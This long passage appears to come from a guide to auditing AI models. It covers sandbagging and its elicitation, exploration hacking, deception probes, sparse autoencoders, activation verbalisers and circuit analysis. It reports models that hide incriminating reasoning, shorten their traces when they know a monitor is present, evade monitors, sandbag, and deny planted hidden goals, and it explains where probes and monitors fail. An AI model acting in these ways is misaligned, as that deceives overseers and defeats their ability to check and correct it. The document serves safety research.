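Training also affects what a model discloses. Dhoot and colleagues compared four stages in the training of OLMo-3, an open model. After training on example answers, the model's reasoning often included the correct answer, the conflict with the hint and the decision to follow the hint anyway. After further training on preferences between answers, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to present the hinted answer as its own conclusion.

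Traces can also mislead without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and give reasoning for each answer. An auditor can check for this with queries alone. When a trace does mention a hint, the model may still have ignored it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) therefore counts a hint as influential only if some step of the reasoning uses it as a reason.

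Reasoning traces have become less informative in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The model can also do many more tasks without written reasoning, so fewer tasks require it to produce a trace. In one test, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, telling the model that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model could evade the company's monitors, though mainly when testers told it to, and that OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

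So an auditor can use a trace to report bad reasoning, but not to rule it out. Raw traces are still useful because a summary written by the developer's software could leave out incriminating reasoning.

### Versions without safety training

When a model refuses a task, the auditor does not learn whether the model could have done it. The auditor can test this with a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If that version writes a working exploit and the released one refuses, the released model probably has the ability too, and its safeguards keep users from accessing it.

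However, the two versions have different weights, so the helpful-only version's behaviour is poor evidence of how often the released model misbehaves. The helpful-only version may also be less capable if it comes from an earlier stage of training. Removing refusals also doesn't help with a model that has learned to give plausible wrong answers, because it gives those answers instead of refusing.

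### Why a little training can reveal an ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long written answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good solution, repeated many times, was often enough to recover most of the ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, recovering it took a few hundred examples.

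A single example can show a model which of its existing ways of responding to use, though it can't teach the model to program. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and that one example may be enough to show which kind to give. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely ways of responding takes about 10 bits of information. The answer to a four-way multiple-choice question, like those in MMLU, supplies at most 2 bits if the options are equally likely, while a written solution can supply many more. This fits the difference between MMLU and the other tasks.

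Without good demonstrations, an auditor can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and a program rewards the successful ones. This is less reliable, because a model that never makes a good attempt gets no reward to learn from. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform in ways that resisted reinforcement learning. Training on demonstrations quickly restored the models' performance, in one case using demonstrations from a smaller model.

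### What a gain after training proves

A higher score after fine-tuning shows that the trained model has the ability. The original model may not have had it, because good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes. Comparing scores before and after training does not show whether the original model had the ability, since a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training.

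Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information the model had to absorb. Before training on each example, the auditor records the model's loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. If *ℓᵢ* is the loss on example *i* and *L* is the trained model's average loss on new examples, the information absorbed from *n* examples is

(*ℓ*₁ − *L*) + (*ℓ*₂ − *L*) + … + (*ℓₙ* − *L*).

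Suppose two models both start with a loss of 5 bits per example and end at 1. The first model's loss drops to 1 after one example, so it has absorbed 4 bits. The second model's loss falls by 1 bit after every 100 examples, so it has absorbed (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × 100 = 1,000 bits. The first model almost certainly had the ability already, and the second probably learned much of it during training. The total depends on the training method, so no fixed number of bits separates the two cases. A model that only has to learn the answer format will also improve quickly at first, which is why Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

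Even if a model had an ability before fine-tuning, it may not have been hiding it. The prompt may have been poor, or the task unclear. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a blind test by the UK AI Security Institute in which training on one demonstration restored every planted hidden ability, but harmless models sometimes gained about 10 percentage points too. To argue that a model was sandbagging, an auditor would have to show that it gained much more than comparable harmless models from the same training.

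An auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could become may not need to know whether an ability that appears after fine-tuning was hidden, badly prompted or new. If customers can fine-tune the model, or anyone can download it, the score after fine-tuning is the relevant one in all three cases. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also suggests comparing a model's safety before and after fine-tuning, to check whether adapting it for a new use has weakened its safeguards.

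Fine-tuning can also test what a model is disposed to do. *Propensities Please* (2026) fine-tunes the open model Kimi K2.6, then tells it that a high test score will lead to the removal of some of its abilities. This tests whether the model would underperform if it believed this. Underperformance would show a propensity to sandbag, but not that the model had sandbagged on any earlier test.

If the score does not rise, the model is more likely to lack the ability, but the strength of this evidence depends on how well the training could bring the ability out. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed the weaker one but often stayed well below their own full ability. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. An auditor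 can first test a training method on locked models, but Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out. There may also be no good demonstrations of abilities that exceed any human expert's.

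## Reading a model's internal states

An auditor with the weights can record a model's activations. A medium-sized model computes about 4,000 activations per token in each of several dozen layers, so a conversation of a few thousand tokens produces hundreds of millions. Nobody can read these directly, so auditors mostly interpret them with linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation verbalisers.

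### Linear probes

A linear probe answers one question about an activation, such as whether the model is lying. To build one, the auditor collects conversations with labels ("honest" or "deceptive"), runs the model on them and saves its activations at a chosen layer and token. Each example is then a list of numbers *h* with a label. The auditor fits another list of numbers *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

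*w*·*h* + *b*

comes out high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. The dot means multiplying each number in *h* by its counterpart in *w* and adding up the results. If an activation had only two numbers, 1.2 and 0.4, and the fit gave *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5, the score would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5. The usual fitting method, logistic regression, would convert this into an 82 per cent probability of deception. The model's own weights stay the same throughout.

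The auditor then chooses a threshold above which the probe flags an answer, often the score that only 1 per cent of ordinary honest answers exceed. Finally, the auditor tests the probe on kinds of deception not in the training examples, because the probe may have learned a shortcut. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a training method from the safety organisation Apollo Research that pairs factual statements with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. A probe trained this way could learn to recognise the instruction rather than deception.

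If a probe does well on new data, the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but the model may not use it. A probe could probably read an applicant's sex from the activations of a loan-screening model because the application includes a first name, but this would not show that sex affects the decision. To find that out, the auditor has to change the activations and see whether the decision changes. If a probe does badly, the information may still be there in another form. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) points out that linear probes can extract only what a weighted sum can pick out.

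### How well deception probes work

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100.

The largest test so far comes from the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a false statement that contradicts something earlier in the transcript. Most of the transcripts take an existing exchange and add a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately, with a true or false reply. The researchers trained linear probes on this set, as well as larger probes that combine many layers and tokens.

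They then tested the probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's task. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything else and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". As a baseline, other language models read the agent's actions, but not its reasoning, and rated how suspicious each step was. In a separate test, eight models denied having a hidden goal, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not.

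| Test | Probe's AUROC | Best or main comparison | Comparison's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tasks in SHADE-Arena | 98.7% | Language model reading the actions | 97.7% |
| Hidden tasks in BashArena | 98.0% | Language model reading the actions | 97.6% |
| Denials of a hidden goal (median of eight models) | 90.8% | The model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" | 91.3% |

The differences in the first two rows are small, but the difference is larger at strict thresholds. When Hollinsworth and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless steps, their best probe for the agent Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspect steps than a monitor based on the open model Kimi K3. Probes also take far less compute to run than a language model that reads everything. But none of the monitors could read the agent's chain of thought, and some commercial models did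 badly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests.

For the hidden goals, reading activations did not work measurably better than asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. An auditor needs only grey-box access to do the latter.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got much worse results. They first repeated the original test, in which Apollo Research had reported that a probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies with 1 per cent false alarms. After they corrected an apparent error in the code that set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

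They also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's sex, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. The Apollo probe scored 0.85 on models instructed to lie and 0.52, barely better than chance, on the models trained to lie. A new probe, trained on the model's answers to "did you lie?", scored 0.81 on the instructed models and 0.65 on the trained ones.

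The threshold was part of the problem. The Apollo probe's AUROC fell only from 91 to 75 per cent, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated the two. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of these models and one other, and reached higher AUROCs on most of those seven. Their larger probes and more varied training data probably helped, though the two teams also asked different questions and selected their examples differently.

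A probe can do worse than chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an average AUROC of 38 per cent for four models after further reinforcement learning, on material unlike the probes' training data. In its own experiments, some probes trained only on examples in which the model complied scored near zero on deceptive ones, mistaking lies for truths almost every time. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive examples scored 100 per cent. This is probably because the true answer and the answer the model is about to give differ only when the model lies, so a probe trained only on honest answers can learn to detect either one.

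### False alarms when deception is rare

These tests contain plenty of deceptive examples. In real use there may be very few, and then most alarms are false even if the probe is good. Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive conversations and flags 1 per cent of honest ones, and that one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive. A million conversations would give these results:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
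|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged conversations are deceptive. In a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest conversations, as many test sets have, 99 per cent of the flagged conversations would be deceptive.

The probe is still useful for deciding what to read, because a reviewer who reads the 10,094 flagged conversations will find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. But the number of flags is almost no evidence of whether the model deceives anyone. A model that never deceived anyone would produce about 10,000 flags, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 100, which is more than the 94 flags that the deceptive conversations add.

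For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. To show that the rate was this low, an auditor would need about 30,000 honest conversations with no false alarms, by the rule of three. Adding a second check with the same accuracy would leave about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms, but only if the two checks' errors were independent, which they probably would not be for two probes trained on the same examples.

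False alarms are harder to avoid with agents because agents take many steps. If a probe has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps, it will flag 39 per cent of honest 50-step tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored individual steps, and they acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

### The missing ground truth

All of these accuracy figures depend on labels, and nobody has a labelled set of real cases in which a model deceived someone on its own initiative. Existing records of agents misleading people show only that a statement was false, and the model may have made a mistake. Researchers therefore use substitutes, mostly lies that they prompt or train a model to tell.

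Hollinsworth and colleagues try to avoid arguments about intent by looking for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They accept several kinds of evidence for what a model believes. The transcript may contain a clear contradiction, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model then says it passed. The model may give a different answer once a pressure or incentive is gone. Or it may have done well in training that required it to learn the fact. Their training set relies on contradictions within the transcript, since anyone can check those without knowing which model wrote the transcript.

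The researchers' most natural test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. No researcher had planted these falsehoods. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 98 per cent on all but the smallest model. However, the falsehoods probably reflect how developers trained the models rather than any plan of the models' own. The test was also easier than real use, because it left out every answer that the grading model did not rate as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful.

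Planted lies have a different weakness. To show that a model is lying, a researcher has to show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues call this circular, because a test set can contain only lies that some method has detected and may leave out those that are hardest to detect. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. One model was meant to believe the user was female and to deny knowing it. In new tasks that depended on the user's sex, it assumed the user was male 23 per cent of the time.

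For their own 13 models, Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the chain of thought mentioned the hidden belief. This made the labels more reliable but favored detectors that read the chain of thought. One of these, a language model acting as a judge, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above that of any probe.

A probe's failures are also hard to interpret without independent evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues got their worst result, an AUROC of 63 per cent, on a model trained to underperform in mathematics and deny doing so. They argue that the model may not have believed it was underperforming, and report that the figure rose to 93 per cent when the conversation included an example of it underperforming. This explanation is plausible, but a bad probe would also have scored badly on the original conversations.

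Another of their models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. It told both groups that it had no hidden goal. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the denials to business customers and 2 per cent of those to free users, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, one that in some sense does not believe it has the goal. An auditor who used the probe only as a free user would have missed the hidden goal.

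Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can add to the evidence in a wider audit. They don't think the detectors can support a claim such as "there is less than a 5 per cent chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping".

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels and can find only what the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It approximates an activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

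*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₙdₙ*

Each direction *d* is a fixed list of numbers, as long as *h*, and each strength *f* is zero or positive. A direction and its strength together make up a feature. There can be many more features than numbers in *h*: one autoencoder for GPT-4 has 16 million. The autoencoder computes the strengths from *h*, and training adjusts this computation and the directions to minimise

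‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *fₙ*)

over a large amount of text. The term on the left is the error of the reconstruction. The other term penalises active features, so that most strengths end up at zero, and a larger *λ* gives a shorter list of features but a worse reconstruction. Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

The features come out of training with numbers instead of names. To name one, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common. If these are all rental agreements, the name might be "contracts". But the feature may also respond to software licences, or only to the word "hereby". The auditor can test the name by using it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Even if the predictions are right, the name only describes when the feature is active,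 not what the model does with it.

An active feature therefore shows that the current activation resembles, in one respect, the activations from the texts used to name the feature. An inactive feature is weaker evidence, so an auditor who finds no active "deception" feature can't conclude that the model is being honest. If the reconstruction accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, no feature captures the other 20 per cent, and a concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training text may not have its own feature.

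*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether editing features changes what a model does. The researchers took prompts for which GPT-2, a small early language model, preferred one form of a verb, and replaced the strengths of five features with those from a prompt that called for the other form. If those features carried the grammatical information that GPT-2 uses, its preference should have switched. With a standard autoencoder, it switched for none of the 512 prompts, no better than when five random features were edited. The most successful alternative set of features worked for 9 per cent. Some of the information may have been in other features or in the reconstruction error, which the edits left unchanged. An auditor who found a "plural subject" feature in this autoencoder would still have been wrong to assume that changing it would change the verb.

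### Activation verbalisers

An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. Anthropic's *Activation oracles* presents one type, which answers questions such as "What is the model's secret word?" It is trained on activations paired with questions whose answers are already known from the text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that the training data contains about 60,000 questions and answers, 300,000 exercises in recovering the model's instructions, and 600,000 in identifying nearby words.

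An oracle has so much practice at recovering text that it can answer correctly without reading anything about the model's internal state. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tests for this with pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary number. The model's reasoning on both problems contained some identical phrases, such as "That means we only need to", although its internal state should have differed. Given the activations from these phrases, the oracle gave the same answer for both problems in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing information. In another test, a language model judged 49 per cent of an oracle's answers to be vague or generic.

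The oracles do use information besides the text. When researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to a model's activations, an oracle detected the change before a language model could detect any difference in the output. *Building better activation oracles* describes a later version with better training data but calls its capability gains marginal.

The other type of verbaliser receives an activation without a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The verbaliser describes an activation in writing, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be attending to at the end of a piece of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser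 for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from them more accurately. A penalty keeps the wording close to normal language.

The accuracy of the reconstruction is

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on a code hidden in the wording.

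However, a false description can still score highly. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the first stage of training. The resulting system, for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.68, although 99.3 per cent of its claims about the text were wrong. A normally trained system scored 0.70, and only 7.6 per cent of its claims were right, down from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning. The descriptions nearly always quote the last word of the text correctly, which may explain the high scores if that word is enough to reconstruct much of the activation.

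Anthropic's verbaliser for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 does better. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an accuracy of 64 per cent for claims about a text's theme, 28 per cent for claims about particular people or things, and 24 per cent for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because these are more often true.

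An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but claims about what the model is planning or believes need other checks. When Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, a description suggested that it was planning to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit references in the description with mouse references, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations, and applied that change to the model. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often used "mouse" or "house", though the edit succeeded only about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the rhyme.

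A model's beliefs are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser's descriptions mention testing less often when a test looks more realistic, and took this as evidence that the verbaliser can detect when a model believes it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that activations recording only that a prompt looks artificial would change in the same way.

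*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tried the method on tasks closer to an audit. The small model Qwen3-8B had to work out a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essayist's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the descriptions contained information that the model had but could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, read only the text and was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either input.

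They also found that longer training can make a verbaliser less useful. All their test scores rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became worse at showing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a book was written, although the reconstructions kept improving. Rewarding true claims in a short final stage made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

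Neither type of verbaliser was presented as a tool that always identifies the cause of a behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* tested whether verbalisers and sparse autoencoders help to identify causes. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour, such as whether renaming a function's parameters would remove a coding error. It could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the three improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, for either of the two models studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But where the change did alter the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly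 linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

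## Finding out why a model produced an output

An auditor can test whether sex affects a loan-screening model's decisions by editing applications. But the model may infer sex from a first name, a job or a hobby, and changing all of these would change the application in other ways. An auditor with the weights can change the model's activations instead.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that in one sense anyone with the weights already knows the cause of every output, because each number follows from earlier ones by known arithmetic. But that account is too long and detailed for a person to understand, so researchers propose a simpler explanation and test it by changing something inside the model and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They can measure and set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an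 economy.

### Replacing activations

A language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers use activation patching to find out which components produce this answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as three runs of the model. The first run uses the original prompt. The second uses an altered one, for example with Mary giving the drink, so the answer should be "John". The third repeats one of the prompts but overwrites a component's activation with its value from the other prompt.

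If swapping in a component's value from the altered prompt stops the model from answering "Mary", the model needed the original value. If swapping the original value into a run on the altered prompt makes the model answer "Mary", that component is enough to produce the answer.

An auditor can also overwrite an activation with zero or with its average over many prompts, and the result can depend on which replacement the auditor chooses. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons (single activations inside a layer) to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. An auditor who stopped there could easily have concluded that the selected neurons held information about particular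 cities. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons, but Yavuz's tests gave no sign that they held information about any particular city.

### Circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers say carries out a particular task. To look for one, they draw the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and the blocks that then transform each token's list of numbers. An edge joins two nodes if one takes the other's output as input. Makou and colleagues used a program that takes one edge at a time, replaces the value passing along it with the value from an altered prompt, and removes the edge if the model's output hardly changes. In Pythia-1.4b, an open model whose graph has 80,581 edges,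 about 3 per cent of them remained.

Researchers judge a circuit by three main scores:

- **Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit's output matches the whole model's. Makou and colleagues add up *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all tokens, where *p* is the whole model's probability for a token and *q* is the circuit's. The sum is zero if the two always agree.
- **Completeness** is how badly the rest of the model does the task without the circuit. If it still does well, the circuit has left something out.
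- **Size** is the share of all edges that the circuit contains. A circuit with every edge would be perfectly faithful but would explain nothing.

Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the whole model's accuracy. When the researchers removed the circuit, the model answered none of 225 test questions correctly in 69 cases, and at most one in the other six. However, a circuit's accuracy depends on how researchers run it. If they keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections, accuracy can rise by up to 85 percentage points. An auditor who reads that a circuit is 95 per cent accurate should ask which method produced the figure.

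### Matching a simple program to a network

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but not what the computation is. Causal abstraction tests claims about the computation. The researcher writes the claimed computation as a simple program, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether changing a variable affects the program's output in the same way that changing the matching part affects the network's output.

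A network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, is meant to return "yes" if exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). It computes two internal values, *a* = *x* + *y* and *b*, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise 0. Its output is *a* − 2*b*, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes".

| *x*, *y* | *a* | *b* | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
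| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

The "either" program checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answers "yes" if only the first condition holds. The "which" program checks whether *x* alone is 1 and whether *y* alone is 1, and answers "yes" if either condition holds. Both programs give the right answer for all four combinations of inputs, so an auditor cannot tell from queries which one describes the network.

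To test the "either" program, an auditor can match "at least one" to *a* being above 0, and "both" to *b* being 1. The auditor then runs the network on (1, 0), but overwrites *b* with its value from (1, 1). The output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as "no". The program also outputs "no" when "both" is switched to true. This test is called an interchange intervention, and the interchange accuracy is the share of such tests in which the program and the network agree. Each of the two values can be tested on 16 pairs of inputs, and the "either" program passes all 32 tests.

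The "which" program fails. Suppose *a* stands for "*x* alone" and *b* for "*y* alone". If we run the network on (0, 0) but overwrite *a* with its value from (0, 1), the network outputs "yes". The program outputs "no", because "*x* alone" is false for (0, 1). No other matching would help, because *a* and *b* have the same values for (0, 1) as for (1, 0).

The rule that translates activations into variables has to be simple, like "*a* is above 0". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any program if the rules can be arbitrarily complex. The paper also reports that flexible rules trained on language models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on the task with Mary and John. Those models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the rules. An auditor can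 guard against this by trying the same method on an untrained model, where it ought to fail.

### How many explanations pass

Even when a model follows a simple rule, several explanations of how it does so may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and 85 circuits did the task perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the activations, and found 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

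They also worked in the other direction, starting with two programs and looking for parts of the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each program. It was so easy to rule out a program in the worked example because that network had only two internal values.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 if they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 if they started from programs. No network had only one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2 per cent did by the second. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations.

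These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree, because two explanations count as incompatible even if they describe the same program and differ only in which neurons run it. XOR also has just four inputs, apart from some added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

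Researchers have found the same thing in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits for the task with Mary and John, and penalised the search for reusing edges from a circuit it had already found. The search found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges and each got every answer right. Removing either one from the model reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, close to chance, although more than 90 per cent of the other circuit's edges remained. Each circuit therefore passes the test for completeness, even though the other can also do the task. But Chen and colleagues ran each circuit with all other edges set to zero, so their result shows that each can do the task alone, not how much the whole model normally relies on it.

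Yavuz found that separate subsets of a single group of neurons can each be enough to change a model's answer. A model asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* should answer "Scar". When Yavuz overwrote 12 neurons with their values from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the model gave the intermediate answer, "Simba". This kind of change made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 such cases across three small models, while changing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common each worked. This happened more often when the model had been less confident of its original answer.

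Real explanations can also conflict. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and published inconsistent explanations of the same model. They recommend preferring explanations that are simple, predict new observations, and are hard to adjust to fit contrary results. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity alone did not single out one explanation.

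### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Two circuits can use different edges and still compute the same thing. Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which a short sequence of words repeats and the model has to supply the word that followed it the first time. They extracted separate circuits for rare words, common words and two groups in between, and the circuits differed. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from different groups shared 37 per cent of their combined edges on average. This could suggest that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

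But two circuits extracted from the same group, using different example words, shared only about 39 per cent of their edges. Edges found in only one group's circuits helped with the other groups 81 to 97 per cent as much as with their own. The model's internal representations were interchangeable between groups. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained six small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the methods distinguished the rules. The differences between the copying circuits therefore came mostly from the search used to find them. This reduces the concern about the number of circuits, but it does not establish which program a circuit carries out. Méloux and colleagues found several candidates for that too.

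Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work the same way without identifying how either one works. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task, then measure how similar two models are by how well a linear formula converts one's activations into the other's. If a model is no more similar to its own variants than to the other model, the two probably share an interpretation. The score is 1 if the model's own variant is the closer match only half the time, as expected by chance, and 0 if it is always the closer match.

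They first tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one model sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. On the task with Mary and John, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. If the method proves reliable, an auditor could study a small model thoroughly and apply the findings to a larger one that works the same way. But the auditor must already know which components don't matter for the task, and Sun and Toneva took that from earlier studies of the same models.

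### Conclusions that survive

An auditor may not need to choose between explanations that make the same predictions. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with a set of candidate explanations, look for an intervention on which two of them disagree, carry it out, and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result. They repeat this until no permitted intervention separates the remaining candidates.

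The method was tested on image classifiers that could have learned to use either a digit's shape or its ink colour, because the two always went together in the training images. Determining how each network would respond to all permitted edits took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The guarantee holds only if the true explanation is among the candidates. When a network had a route around a component that every candidate relied on, some guarantees failed without warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69 per cent of the failures, so an auditor who uses this method should reserve some interventions for random checks.

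A claim that some set of components is enough to control a behaviour also survives, because finding one such set proves it. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum number of interventions needed to support such a claim. For a 5 per cent risk of error, it is about 3/*D*, where *D* measures how much one intervention reveals, on average, about whether the claim is true. The 3 is the same as in the rule of three. Suppose the claim is that swapping certain attention heads changes the answer more than 90 per cent of the time. The auditor needs at least 180 interventions if the true rate is 95 per cent, and at least about 5,200 if it is 91 per cent.

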